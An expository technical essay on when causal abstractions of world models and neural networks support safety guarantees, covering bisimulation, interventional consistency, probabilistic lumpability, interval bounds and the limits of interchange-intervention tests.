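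If we set the first bit to 1 when both bits are 0, the copy machine turns its lamp on at the next step and the AND machine leaves its lamp off. If the AND machine is the abstract model and τ leaves everything unchanged, the lamp is on when we intervene before abstracting and off when we abstract before intervening.

The lamps still agree if we set the first bit to 0, the second bit to 1, or both bits to the same value, so the choice of allowed interventions matters here too. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) gives a reason to restrict that choice, which is that some interventions may not correspond to any well-defined experiment. Like bisimilar machines, causal models can agree on everything we can observe without intervening but disagree once we fix a variable, and *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) gives examples.

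### When the implication holds

Suppose the concrete state z consists of groups of variables z₁, …, zₖ, perhaps with other variables that the abstract model ignores. Each abstract variable yᵢ depends only on its own group, so yᵢ = τᵢ(zᵢ), as in the alignments used for constructive abstraction. Suppose also that τ(f(z, a)) = g(τ(z), a) for every state z and action a, including states the system cannot reach.

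We can set a group once or hold it fixed permanently. If we set group i to a value v once, only yᵢ changes in the abstract state, and it becomes τᵢ(v). Setting the group and then applying τ therefore gives the same abstract state as applying τ and then setting yᵢ to τᵢ(v). Both systems then follow their usual rules. The step equation holds at every state, including the new one, so the next states correspond, and so do all later ones.

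A permanent fix changes the rules themselves, because it puts the group back to v after every step:

- f′(z, a) is f(z, a) with group i set to v;
- g′(y, a) is g(y, a) with yᵢ set to τᵢ(v).

By the step equation, τ maps f(z, a) to g(τ(z), a). Setting group i in f(z, a) and yᵢ in g(τ(z), a) preserves this correspondence, as we have just seen. So τ(f′(z, a)) = g′(τ(z), a), which is a step equation for the changed systems. The same argument covers fixes to several groups at once, and fixes that begin and end at different times.

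This implication is the converse of the earlier derivation of bisimulation from consistency. For a deterministic model and a map that works group by group, the step equation holds at every state if and only if exact consistency holds for interventions on whole groups.

The two machines violate one of the assumptions, and which one depends on the map. If τ leaves everything unchanged, it treats each bit separately, but the step equation fails when the bits are 1 and 0. Another map satisfies the equation everywhere by ignoring the copy machine's second bit and using the first for both abstract bits, so that 1 and 0 translate to 1 and 1, where the AND machine also lights its lamp. But then no intervention on the copy machine corresponds to setting just one bit of the AND machine. So even a bisimulation that covers every concrete state does not guarantee interventional consistency if its map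 mixes the groups.

The derivation also requires interventions to set whole groups. Imagine two tanks that swap their contents at every step, and an abstract model that records only the total amount of water. The total never changes, so the step equation holds at every state. Suppose someone empties only the left tank when the total is 3 litres. If the left tank held 1 litre, the new total is 2, and if it held 2 litres, the new total is 1. The abstract state was the same in both cases, so no abstract rule can give the correct new total for both.

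Replacing a group's mechanism with another function is much like fixing it. If the new function's translated result depends only on the abstract state and the action, the replacement has a matching abstract mechanism and the step equation still holds. Otherwise, the replacement has no abstract counterpart.

Lorenz and Tull prove a related result for general causal models, with one equation for each abstract mechanism instead of one for each time step. They show that one can define a potentially broad class of constructive abstractions through mechanisms and input-output behaviour alone, without mentioning interventions. A constructive abstraction of a deterministic model belongs to this class if other groups influence each group only through the groups of its direct causes. It is an open question whether all the abstractions that are interesting in practice meet this condition.

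The timing of an intervention also matters. *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* (Ibeling and Icard, 2018) defines an intervention on a program as setting a variable at the start and then ignoring anything the program does to change it. In the paper's example, Alf is in trouble, and each of two neighbours, Bea and Cam, looks to see whether the other is already helping. Neither is, so both set out and never check again. But if we fix "Bea is helping" from the start, Cam sees this and stays at home. The intervention changes the outcome even though Bea would have helped anyway. This is no longer puzzling if each moment has its own variable, because "Bea is helping at the start" and "Bea is helping at the end" are then different facts, and only the second is true without the intervention. The intervention map ω therefore has to translate when an intervention applies as well as which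 value it sets.

### Bisimulation under intervention

One can also add interventions to the definition of bisimulation, instead of deriving consistency from the step equation. *Causality and Decision-making* (Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym, 2025) does this for systems made of interacting components, such as the services behind a website. Each component has a set of possible behaviours, and a configuration assigns one to each component. An *influence rule* computes a component's next behaviour from its current one and the behaviours of certain other components. At each step, one component applies its rule and the others stay the same. The configurations are thus the states of a transition system, labelled with basic facts.

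An intervention permanently replaces the rules of some components. The new rules may depend only on the components that the old ones could depend on. Chakraborty and colleagues contrast this with structural causal models, where an intervention usually fixes a value. A new rule can do more than fix a value, since it can still respond to other components. But a rule that always returns the same behaviour does slightly less, because it takes effect only when its component next applies it, and other components may react to the old behaviour until then.

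Their logic has "not", "and", "after every step" and "after some step", together with two less familiar operators:

- ⟨θ⟩φ means that there is some intervention after which φ is true;
- φ ∗ ψ means that the system splits into two overlapping parts, one satisfying φ and the other ψ, which affect each other only through the components they share.

Two systems, each in a given configuration, are *bisimilar under intervention* if they meet these conditions:

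- the same basic facts hold in both;
- each can match every step of the other, and the resulting configurations are again bisimilar under intervention;
- for every intervention on either system there is an intervention on the other such that the changed systems, still in their old configurations, are bisimilar under intervention.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove by induction on the formula that two such systems satisfy the same formulas. If some intervention makes φ true in one system, then by the last condition, some intervention on the other makes the two changed systems bisimilar under intervention, so φ is true in both.

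They prove the converse for systems with finitely many components and behaviours. If two such systems satisfy the same formulas without ∗, they are bisimilar under intervention. Suppose an intervention on system A had no match in system B. Only finitely many interventions on B are possible, and for each of them some formula is true of the changed A and false of the changed B. Joining these formulas with "and" gives a single formula φ, and ⟨θ⟩φ is then true of A and false of B. With infinitely many interventions, there might be no such finite formula. The result also covers systems that agree on all formulas, since they agree on the ones without ∗.

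(The published version needs two small repairs. Its definition of ⟨θ⟩ has the system take a step after the intervention, but the proofs omit this step. And the proof of the converse puts a separate ⟨θ⟩ in front of each formula before joining them, which is not enough, because different interventions on B could make different formulas true.)

### Where the idea comes from

The extra condition comes from sabotage logic. Van Benthem (2005), in *An Essay on Sabotage and Obstruction*, asked how much harder a task becomes when an opponent tries to prevent it, for instance when a demon obstructs someone looking for a route through a network. Sabotage modal logic describes such situations with an operator that means "after some step is removed, φ is true".

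Aucher, van Benthem and Grossi, in *Modal Logics of Sabotage Revisited*, define the matching kind of bisimulation, in which every removal of a step from one system must have a counterpart in the other. If all the labels are the same, a single state that steps to itself is bisimilar in the ordinary sense to a pair of states that step to each other. But removing the first system's only step leaves it stuck, while the pair can still move once after losing the step that leads back to the starting state.

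As with interventions, systems that are bisimilar in this stronger sense satisfy the same formulas. Aucher and colleagues prove the converse for models that are "ω-saturated", a technical condition that replaces the assumption of finiteness in the other proof. They also recall that checking a sabotage formula on a finite model is PSPACE-complete when there are several kinds of step. This means it is as hard as any problem that can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input.

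### Matching interventions by name

Bisimulation under intervention still doesn't distinguish the copy machine from the AND machine. Suppose the rules allow both lamps to depend on both bits, even though the copy machine doesn't use its second bit. We can then match any intervention on the AND machine by replacing all the copy machine's rules with the AND machine's new ones. This makes the two machines identical, and the same method works in the other direction. So they are bisimilar under intervention, even though setting the first bit to 1 distinguishes them.

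The definition allows this because any intervention on one machine may be matched with any intervention on the other. In causal abstraction, ω fixes the match in advance, so "set the first bit to 1" on one machine must correspond to "set the first bit to 1" on the other, and the machines fail the test.

We can get the same effect with ordinary bisimulation by adding each intervention to both systems as a step with its own name. If the two machines have a step called "set the first bit to 1", no bisimulation can match them, because their lamps differ one step later. If an intervention holds a variable fixed permanently, the state also has to record that the intervention is in force. Ordinary bisimulation therefore misses only the interventions that the transition systems leave out.

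### Faults and edited states

Ordinary bisimulation is enough for questions about undisturbed runs, but not for questions about component faults. Suppose the two bits come from obstacle sensors and the lamp is a brake. While both sensors work, the copy machine and the AND machine brake at the same moments. If the second sensor sticks at 0, the copy machine still brakes for an obstacle but the AND machine does not. A proof that the copy machine brakes for obstacles under this fault would therefore be wrong about the AND machine.

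Choosing a repair raises the same problem. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a website whose front end shows an error because the user database has failed. They consider three interventions: repairing the database, showing stored copies of pages, and returning out-of-date user profiles. In their analysis, only the first two guarantee recovery. The assumed costs are 10, 5 and 2, so the lowest-cost intervention that guarantees recovery is showing stored pages. Finding that answer with an abstract model of the website requires matching each intervention with its own abstract version. Knowing only that *some* abstract intervention has the same effect would not be enough.

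Engineers also edit the internal states of neural networks. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that in most applications it is unclear which actions count as interventions on a variable, but that for a network's activations it seems clear. We can therefore list exactly which edits a guarantee should cover and check the step equation at every state those edits can lead to.

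An edit to part of a group, such as emptying one of the two tanks, may have no fixed translation into an abstract edit. If the step equation holds everywhere, we can still apply τ to the edited state, which here means measuring the total again, and predict what happens from there. But we can do this only after the edit, when we know the new concrete state. To prove in advance that such an edit is safe, we would have to consider every abstract state it might lead to.

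## What changes when the world model is stochastic?

Many world models output a probability for each possible next state instead of a single prediction. Suppose the robot in the corridor sometimes slips, so that each move goes one position the wrong way with probability 0.05. Going right from position 1 then leads to position 2 with probability 0.95 and into the pit with probability 0.05. Some run now ends in the pit whatever the robot does, so we can't guarantee that no run reaches it. The useful guarantee is instead a bound on the probability of reaching the pit.

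### Merging states with the same probabilities

Larsen and Skou (1989), in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing*, adapted bisimulation to such systems. A grouping of states is a *probabilistic bisimulation* if any two states in the same group

- carry the same labels;
- have, for every action and every group C, the same total probability of moving into C.

Only the total matters. Two merged states may divide that probability differently among the members of C.

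Kemeny and Snell had already studied the second condition for Markov chains, which have no actions and whose next-state probabilities depend only on the current state. A chain is *strongly lumpable* for a grouping if all states in a group have the same probability of moving to each group. As *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) explains, these shared probabilities are the transition probabilities of the merged chain. Its example is the weather in the Land of Oz, where we can merge rain and snow into "bad weather" because sunshine is equally likely after either. It also uses symmetry as a shortcut, since swapping rain and snow leaves all the transition probabilities unchanged, which is enough to show that we can merge them.

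The shortcut also works for the colour of the robot's wall. Shifting every colour by one leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so we can still ignore the colour when the robot slips. The three bands fail the test because moving right can lead into the pit from position 1 but not from position 2.

Exact lumpability is rare. *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains* (2022) states that the lumpable chains for any given grouping form a null set, so a chain with randomly chosen probabilities has zero probability of being lumpable. We should not expect a trained network's probabilities to match exactly unless something such as a symmetry forces them to be equal.

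### Which probability bounds carry over

PCTL, a relative of CTL, replaces "on every run" and "on some run" with bounds on the probability of a certain kind of run, such as "the probability of reaching the pit within ten steps is at most 0.1".

To see why a probabilistic bisimulation preserves this kind of property, let pₖ(s) be the probability of reaching the pit within k steps from state s. For k = 0, this is 1 in the pit and 0 elsewhere, so merged states agree because they carry the same labels. Now suppose they agree for some k, and write pₖ(C) for the shared value in group C. For any state s outside the pit,

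pₖ₊₁(s) = the sum over all groups C of P(s, C) × pₖ(C),

where P(s, C) is the probability of moving from s into C. Merged states have the same P(s, C), so they agree for k + 1 as well, and therefore for every number of steps.

In *Comparative branching-time semantics for Markov chains* (2005), Baier, Katoen and colleagues show that two states of a Markov chain are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same PCTL formulas.

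If a controller can choose between actions, bisimilar systems still satisfy the same PCTL formulas, but *Bisimulations and Logical Characterizations on Continuous-time Markov Decision Processes* (2012) recalls that systems satisfying the same formulas need not be bisimilar. Suppose two actions lead to three destinations with probabilities (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). Adding a third action with probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) doesn't change the highest or lowest probability of reaching any set of destinations, and PCTL can express nothing else about the choice. But no random mixture of the first two actions produces the third action's probabilities, so the systems with and without it are not bisimilar.

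### A bound that is true only on average

Interventional consistency also has a probabilistic version, in which the two routes must lead to the same distribution over abstract outcomes. If this holds whenever we set the world model to a state z and choose an action a, then the probability of moving from z into each group under a equals the abstract model's probability of moving there from τ(z). Merged states have the same τ(z), so they have the same probabilities of moving into each group, which is the lumpability condition. If their labels also match, the grouping is a probabilistic bisimulation.

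The argument requires consistency for *every* concrete state that maps to a given abstract state. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues, 2023) includes this requirement by defining consistency as an equality of matrices that list the probabilities separately for each concrete setting. Méloux and colleagues also state their condition for each concrete intervention.

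The result is different if "set the state to near" means choosing position 1 or 2 with equal chance. Suppose the original robot, which never slips, moves left. It falls into the pit from position 1 and stays in "near" from position 2, so each outcome has probability 0.5. An abstract model with these probabilities is consistent for this intervention. We can use it to prove that one move left from "near" leads to the pit with probability at most 0.5, but this bound is false for a robot at position 1, which falls in with probability 1.

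After a second move left, the abstract model is wrong even on average. It gives a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 that the robot has reached the pit, but a robot that starts at position 1 or 2 is certain to be there. A robot that is still in "near" after the first move must be at position 1, so positions 1 and 2 are no longer equally likely.

### Averages that stay correct

For some systems, the averages stay correct forever. A Markov chain is *weakly lumpable* if the merged process is also a Markov chain for at least one initial distribution. Strong lumpability requires the merged process to be a Markov chain for every initial distribution, with the same transition probabilities for all of them.

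*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that can be pictured as a house with two floors. Rooms 1 and 2 are on floor A, and rooms 3 and 4 are on floor B. A robot in room 1 or 3 always goes to a random room on floor A, and a robot in room 2 or 4 always goes to a random room on floor B. The next room may be the one it is already in. If the robot starts in a random room, the sequence of floors has the same distribution as a series of fair coin tosses. An abstract model that gives each floor a probability of 0.5 at every step is therefore correct at any horizon.

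With a thousand robots in random rooms, we could use this model to predict that about half will be on floor B after the next step. But if we know that a robot is in room 2, it is certain to be on floor B next, so a bound of 0.5 is wrong.

The averages stay correct because a robot that arrives on a floor is equally likely to be in either room, whatever floors it visited before. *Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* (2024) treats this as a case of *exact lumping*, in which the groups visited earlier never change the relative probabilities of the states within the current group. According to *A Lumpability-Driven Taxonomy of Strong and Weak Stochastic Bisimilarities* (2026), strong lumpability constrains the flow of probability out of merged states, while exact lumpability constrains the flow into them. Neither implies the other, and only strong lumpability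 makes a bound valid for each state separately.

### Distributions that hide differences

Beckers and Halpern's uniform transformations must work for every distribution over the concrete model's inputs, so that a convenient choice of distribution can't hide differences between the models. Their example shows that a single distribution can hide the differences between any two models, however unrelated. Suppose one model describes a thermostat and the other an election. Each model's random inputs are fixed so that it has only one possible outcome, and no interventions are allowed. If τ maps every state of the thermostat model to the outcome of the election model, the election model is an exact transformation of the thermostat model. A similar map works in the other direction.

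Now suppose the robot's starting position is an input that can be 1 or 2. A uniform transformation must also work for the distribution that puts the robot at position 1 with certainty, where a move left always ends in the pit. An abstract model that chooses between "pit" and "near" by tossing a coin can match this only if the coin may be biased rather than fair, and the coin then represents the starting position. An upper bound on the probability of reaching the pit must hold for every bias, so the lowest upper bound we can prove is 1, which is the correct probability for position 1.

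Uniform transformations can also require more than a probability bound needs. Suppose two merged states each lead to the pit with probability 0.5 and otherwise to the same safe state, but the first leads to the pit when the noise is "heads" and the second when it is "tails". The two states are bisimilar, so all PCTL bounds carry over. But if the noise is always heads, the first state leads to the pit and the second never does, so no uniform transformation can merge them if we are allowed to set the state. The difference between the states matters if we ask whether a robot that fell into the pit would have been safe in the other state with the same noise. For a PCTL bound, we can keep the model's own noise distribution, as long as we check each concrete state separately.

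Distributions can also hide mistakes in τ. According to *Neural Causal Abstractions*, a transformation can stay exact when we rearrange which values τ maps to which, provided the rearranged values have the same probability, even if the new mapping makes no causal sense. D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle*, learn a map by matching the distributions of two models without interventions, and acknowledge that the best match may not be the true abstraction. In their main application, all variables are normally distributed with mean zero, so a map that reverses the sign of every abstract variable fits the data equally well.

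### Dynamic consistency and the Markov test

The two conditions that Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues place on groups of brain states avoid averaging by comparing the states in a group one by one. Dynamic consistency, the condition on the next cognitive state, is strong lumpability with interventional probabilities instead of observed ones.

Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues applied their method to recordings from five immobilised worms, made without stimulating individual neurons. Because they could not set neuronal states directly, they tested whether the sequence of cognitive states was a Markov chain. They checked whether the previous cognitive state helps to predict the next one when the present one is known. If they did not find sufficient evidence that it does, they concluded that the grouping was dynamically consistent.

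The house with two floors is a counterexample to this inference. Its successive floors are independent, like coin tosses, so the previous floor never helps to predict the next one and the grouping passes the test. But dynamic consistency fails, because room 1 always leads to floor A and room 2 to floor B. Kemeny and Snell's theorem, as *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) states it, requires the merged process to be a Markov chain for *every* initial distribution. Recordings of a system in its usual state cover only one, so the test can rule out a grouping but not confirm it.

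### Causal closure

Rosas and colleagues call a simplified process *causally closed* if its past contains everything in the detailed past that matters for its future. They prove that this holds exactly when someone who knows the simplified past can't predict the simplified future any better by learning the detailed past. The floors of the house fail this condition, because knowing the room lets us predict the next floor perfectly.

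Strong lumpability implies causal closure for Markov chains that can get from any state to any other, do not move in a fixed cycle, and have settled into their long-run distribution. For these chains, the converse also holds if the simplified process is itself a Markov chain.

The second condition in the converse is necessary because causal closure allows memory. One of their examples has the same form as the British traffic light whose four states we grouped into "stop" and "go". Someone who has just seen "stop" twice knows that "go" comes next, so the past groups are enough to predict the next one perfectly. But "stop" on its own does not determine the next group, so the grouping is neither lumpable nor a bisimulation. We could add the previous group to the abstract state, but here that would recover all four original states.

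The requirement that the chain can get from any state to any other is a serious restriction for safety, because our robot can't leave the pit. If it always goes left and never slips, its only long-run behaviour is to sit there. The bands are then causally closed, because we can predict that the robot will stay in the pit without knowing its exact position. We learn nothing from this about the risk on the way there. Rosas and colleagues define causal closure through observed probabilities, and they note that it supports conclusions about interventions only if the system is fully observed.

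### Ranges instead of single probabilities

When an abstraction merges states with different transition probabilities, we need a probabilistic counterpart of over-approximation. An obvious candidate is *probabilistic simulation*. Following Larsen and Skou, *On Probabilistic Applicative Bisimulation and Call-by-Value λ-Calculi* (2014) defines it by an inequality. If an abstract state t simulates a concrete state s, then for every action and every set X of states, the probability of moving from s into X is at most the probability of moving from t to states that simulate some state in X.

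For an abstraction map and an abstract model with fixed probabilities, this condition is no weaker than lumpability. It requires that the probability of moving from s into each group not exceed the corresponding abstract probability. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, they must be equal. An over-approximation therefore has to allow a range of probabilities.

An *interval Markov decision process* gives, for each abstract state and action, a lower and an upper bound on the probability of moving to each abstract state. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for systems whose dynamics are unknown. In this version, an imaginary opponent may choose new probabilities within the bounds at every step, and a guarantee has to hold whatever the opponent chooses.

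The bounds must cover every concrete state behind the abstract one. For the slipping robot, going right from "near" gives these ranges:

| Next band | From position 1 | From position 2 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| pit | 0.05 | 0 | 0 to 0.05 |
| near | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.95 |
| far | 0 | 0.95 | 0 to 0.95 |

If we are unsure of the robot's position, its probabilities are an average of the two middle columns, and any such average stays within the ranges. The opponent can therefore always choose the robot's actual probabilities, so every bound we prove against the opponent also holds for the robot. This remains true if someone puts the robot at position 1 or 2, because the ranges cover both.

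For the original robot going left from "near", the probability of reaching the pit is 1 from position 1 and 0 from position 2, so the range is 0 to 1. This range is a safe replacement for the false bound of 0.5, but it doesn't exclude any probability.

The ranges for the slipping robot are more informative. One move right from "near" leads to the pit with probability at most 0.05. Over ten moves right, the opponent can keep the robot in "near" with probability 0.95 on each move and otherwise send it into the pit, so the bound grows to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. The real probability over ten moves is about 0.053 from position 1 and 0.003 from position 2.

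In *Don't Know in Probabilistic Systems*, Fecher, Leucker and Wolf (2006) check abstract Markov chains with a logic whose answers are true, false and "don't know". In the table, the statement "the next step leads to the pit with probability at most 0.1" is true, and the same statement with "at least 0.2" is false. With "at most 0.01", the answer is "don't know" because the statement is true at position 2 and false at position 1.

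Another approach keeps single probabilities but allows them to be slightly wrong. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024) study several ways of doing this in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*. If, for every concrete state, the abstract probability of moving into any set of groups is off by at most ε, then predictions about k steps are off by at most kε. With an error of 0.01 per step, this bound is useless after 100 steps because it reaches 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities. Nazeri and colleagues put the uncertainty into the individual steps partly because such accumulated error bounds are loose over long runs.

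Ranges become loose over long runs too, as the bound of 0.40 shows, but a finer abstraction can tighten them. If we split "near" into its two positions, as we did to remove the false counterexample, the opponent can no longer treat a robot at position 2 as being next to the pit. The ten-step bound from position 1 then falls from 0.40 to just over 0.053, almost exactly the real value.

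## What do intervention tests on a trained network establish?

Intervention tests can show that a network and its abstract model rarely disagree on interventions like the ones in the sample. The derivations of bisimulation require the consistency equation to hold exactly at every state, which these tests do not establish.

### Perfect scores for wrong models

Interchange interventions are convenient because researchers can make them in both models without writing down τ. Comparing the internal values afterwards would require τ to translate the network's activations. Interchange intervention accuracy avoids this by comparing only the outputs, which usually need no translation.

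An abstract model can therefore score 100% on these tests and still contain mechanisms that the network lacks. As an extreme example, if the network always outputs 0, any abstract model that multiplies its final result by 0 passes every test, however elaborate its earlier calculations. The same can happen whenever an invented part of the abstract model has no effect on its output.

The score also depends on how many parts we replace at once. Suppose a network checks five times whether a number lies between 5 and 10, and answers yes if at least four of the checks succeed. In a faulty abstract model, two of the five parts check only that the number is at least 5, two check only that it is at most 10, and one checks both. If we replace one part at a time, the network and the abstract model always give the same answer, because at least four checks still succeed for a number in the range and at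 most three do for any other number.

Replacing two parts exposes the error. With base input 3 and source input 7, the two parts that check for "at least 5" are replaced. In the abstract model, these two checks and the two for "at most 10" then all succeed, so the model outputs yes. In the network, only the two replaced checks succeed, so it outputs no.

### Checking one mechanism at a time

We can check each abstract mechanism separately, as the step equation checks a single step of a world model, instead of following an intervention all the way to the output. This local check needs an explicit τ. If it succeeds for every possible value, the two models also agree about all later effects. But local and global checks can disagree when we test only a sample of values.

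Suppose a hidden unit stays at 0 in every normal run, and the abstract model treats it as a constant. The model passes a local check on normal activations because the unit is always 0. A global check may combine activations from several inputs in a way that switches the unit on, which can then affect the output. A local check can also combine inputs, but it never passes the unusual result on to the next mechanism.

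Duplicate mechanisms cause a similar disagreement. If a network does the same calculation twice and averages the results, a local check may accept an abstract model that contains only one copy. A global check rejects it, because changing one copy moves the network's output only half as far as the abstract model predicts.

Small errors can also grow. If one simulation of a double pendulum uses 64-bit numbers and another uses 32-bit numbers, a local check finds only a tiny rounding error at each step. But the motion is chaotic, so after enough steps the two simulated pendulums swing quite differently, and a global check finds a large error.

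### Translating in both directions

Palumbo and colleagues compare internal values as well as outputs. They split a network into components that run one after another and pair each with one step of the proposed explanation. After each component, a map α translates the activations into symbols, and a map γ translates symbols back into activations.

The names come from abstract interpretation, but this γ returns a single typical activation instead of the set of all activations that fit a symbol. Palumbo and colleagues object to using the inverse of τ as γ because many activations may translate to the same symbol, and one would then have to run the network on all of them at once. Running it on one typical activation is easy but shows only what happens after that activation, while a safety proof has to cover every activation that fits the symbol.

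Their definition has four main axioms. Each must hold with probability at least 1 − ε for an input drawn at random from a chosen distribution:

- *prefix equivalence*: if we run the network up to some point and translate with α, we get what the explanation computes from the input by itself;
- *component equivalence*: the same is true if the explanation starts from the network's translated state one component earlier, and so performs only one step;
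- *prefix replaceability*: if the explanation does the work up to some point, γ translates its result into activations and the network finishes the job, the output stays the same;
- *component replaceability*: the output also stays the same if the explanation replaces only one component.

Component equivalence is the step equation, but only for activations that the sampled inputs produce, and only with high probability.

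### A network that solves logic puzzles

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They had trained it to decide whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has five true-or-false variables and ten clauses, such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false", and it can be true if some choice of values satisfies every clause. The network classified 99.76% of the test formulas correctly.

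In their explanation, the network's first layer converts the formula into a list of clauses. The second layer checks the formula against the 32 possible choices of values. Only 34 of this layer's 512 hidden neurons matter, and these respond to formulas that particular choices satisfy. If any of the 34 is active enough, the network outputs "satisfiable".

In the test of the first step, α compares the network's activations with a typical activation for each possible clause and picks the closest. It recovered the right clauses for every test formula, counting "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₁" as the same clause, which puts the failure rate below 0.0000374 with 95% confidence. If the order has to match, the failure rate may be as high as 85%. That figure and those below are also upper bounds with 95% confidence.

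Even when the clauses were right, replacing the first layer with the explanation changed the final answer for up to 4.2% of formulas. So something in the real activations besides the clauses must affect the answer.

They tried two explanations for the neurons. In the simple one, a neuron is active if at least one choice from its own list satisfies the formula. The other uses small decision trees, in which a neuron can also become less active when a particular choice satisfies the formula.

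| Failure rate (upper bound) | Simple rules | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is wrong about at least one neuron | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| The answer changes when the explanation replaces everything up to the neurons | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple rules describe the neurons less accurately but preserve the answer better. Someone who compared only outputs would therefore choose them, even though they are wrong about the neurons for almost a third of formulas.

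The low rates in the second row also depend on γ setting every active neuron to 2. The network's own neurons often don't reach that level, and α counts them as active above 0.5. Without this boost, the answer changes for up to 13.5% of formulas with the simple rules and 24.9% with the decision trees.

Their second case is a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder on division by 113. Nanda and colleagues had already explained that it represents the numbers as angles, adds the angles using trigonometric identities and picks the answer that fits best. Palumbo and colleagues found no mismatches, which gave an upper bound of 0.000335.

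This result depends on what counts as a match. For the middle step, two internal states count as equal if they have the same effects on everything that follows. Comparing the numbers rounded to one decimal place instead raised the bound to 1.

The network has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, so one could test them all instead of relying on statistics. The results would be conclusive for ordinary runs, but not for internal states that only an intervention can produce.

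### Accurate parts and an inaccurate whole

An explanation can be accurate about each component but inaccurate about the whole network. Suppose each component fails its test on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The explanation is right after i components if it was right one component earlier and component i does not fail, so after i components it is wrong on at most iε of the inputs. This bound soon becomes useless as i grows, like the similar bound for slightly wrong transition probabilities. Even if the failures are independent, an explanation with ε = 0.01 is guaranteed to be right through 100 components on only about 37% of inputs (0.99¹⁰⁰).

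The replacement tests are harder to combine. Palumbo and colleagues derive a similar bound for them only by assuming that γ exactly undoes α and that no component of the network loses information.

They also deliberately damaged their explanation of the logic network, replacing each clause with a random one 1% of the time. Since a formula has ten clauses, this affected almost one formula in ten. The results of the component tests for the later steps did not change, because each test starts from the network's own activations. The prefix tests detected the damage. With the decision trees, the bound on errors about the neurons rose from 18.2% to 21.2%, and the bound on wrong final answers from 1.3% to 3.2%.

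Errors in individual components can also leave the final answer unchanged. The undamaged explanation is often wrong about some neuron but rarely about the answer, because one sufficiently active neuron is enough for "satisfiable". Adding up the component errors would make this explanation look much less reliable than it is.

A world model runs the same component at every time step, so a test of single steps is a component test. A statement about a run of 1,000 steps is a prefix statement about 1,000 components.

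### Which scores detect a broken abstraction?

Méloux and colleagues compared scores on systems ranging from a gas of particles to the MOS 6502, a processor they describe at the levels of transistors, logic gates and instructions. They also built six small cases in which the fault is hard to see without interventions.

Interchange intervention accuracy detected two of the six faults, while the proposed measure, *Causal Abstraction Error*, detected all six. Causal Abstraction Error averages the distance between the two sides of the consistency equation over random interventions, including interventions on variables that the abstract model ignores. When interventions on these ignored variables were left out, it missed two of the faults.

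The result for interchange intervention accuracy is puzzling because one of the faults it detected shows up only at a value that no input produces, and an interchange intervention, as usually defined, never inserts such a value. It also missed a fault that the usual definition would catch. In that case, the system computes m = 2x + 1 and then y = 1.5m + 0.5, while the abstract model computes y = 3x + 2 directly from x. If the base is 0 and the source is 1, m becomes 3, so the system outputs 5 while the abstract model outputs 2. The way the test was implemented may therefore partly explain the score of two out of six.

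The evidence for disturbing ignored variables is also narrower than the size of the benchmark suggests. Only two of the main systems, a logic circuit and a gene network, have ignored variables. The rest of the evidence comes from the small cases.

For most systems, about 30 random interventions were enough to tell the valid abstraction from the broken one, because most of the broken abstractions are often wrong. To study rarer errors, Méloux and colleagues used transformers that rank the numbers in a list, and an abstract model that fails only when the first number is the smallest. This happens with probability 1/n in a list of length n, and the number of tests needed grew in proportion to n.

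To have a 95% chance of finding an error that affects a fraction p of tests, we need about 3/p tests, regardless of the network's size. For an error that affects one test in a million, that is about three million tests.

Méloux and colleagues average the errors from different interventions, partly because a sample gives a good estimate of the average. Zennaro and colleagues take the largest error, which is closer to what a safety guarantee requires but much harder to estimate, because the largest error in a sample is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

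### When the map does the computing

A test can also succeed because the map from network to abstract model is very flexible. Researchers often transform each layer's activations with a reversible function, called an *alignment map*, before matching groups of the new coordinates with abstract variables. This function is usually a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* studies what happens when the alignment map can be any reversible function.

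Its theorem, that any algorithm then matches any network, has five conditions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as they are for text;
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
- in every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition means that the input can always be recovered from the activations, so the map can compute the values the algorithm's variables would have. The third means that after an intervention, the inverse map can return activations that produce whatever output the algorithm predicts. Constructing such a map requires complete knowledge of both the network and the algorithm, and the paper compares this to extreme overfitting.

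The experiments show that computers can learn maps of this kind. In one task, the network is given two pairs of objects and must answer yes if both pairs match or both differ, and no if only one pair matches. A natural algorithm first decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Using rotations, the researchers found these intermediate results in the early layers of a small trained network, but much less well in the third layer. Using flexible maps, which were small reversible neural networks, they found them almost perfectly in every layer. Flexible maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

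Another experiment used Pythia, a family of language models. The task is to complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The algorithm identifies the order of the names and chooses the recipient accordingly. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the network solves the task. The largest model tested started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map was almost perfect from the start of training, whereas the accuracy of rotations roughly followed the model's progress.

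The researchers measured these scores on examples they had not used to train the maps, so the maps had not simply memorised individual sentences. But accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences.

A proof that covers every state holds however complicated τ is, but the theorem does not supply such a proof, because it covers only interventions whose values come from inputs. When τ is complicated, success on a sample gives us little reason to expect success elsewhere, because τ can fit the tested kind of input and fail on another, as it did with the new names.

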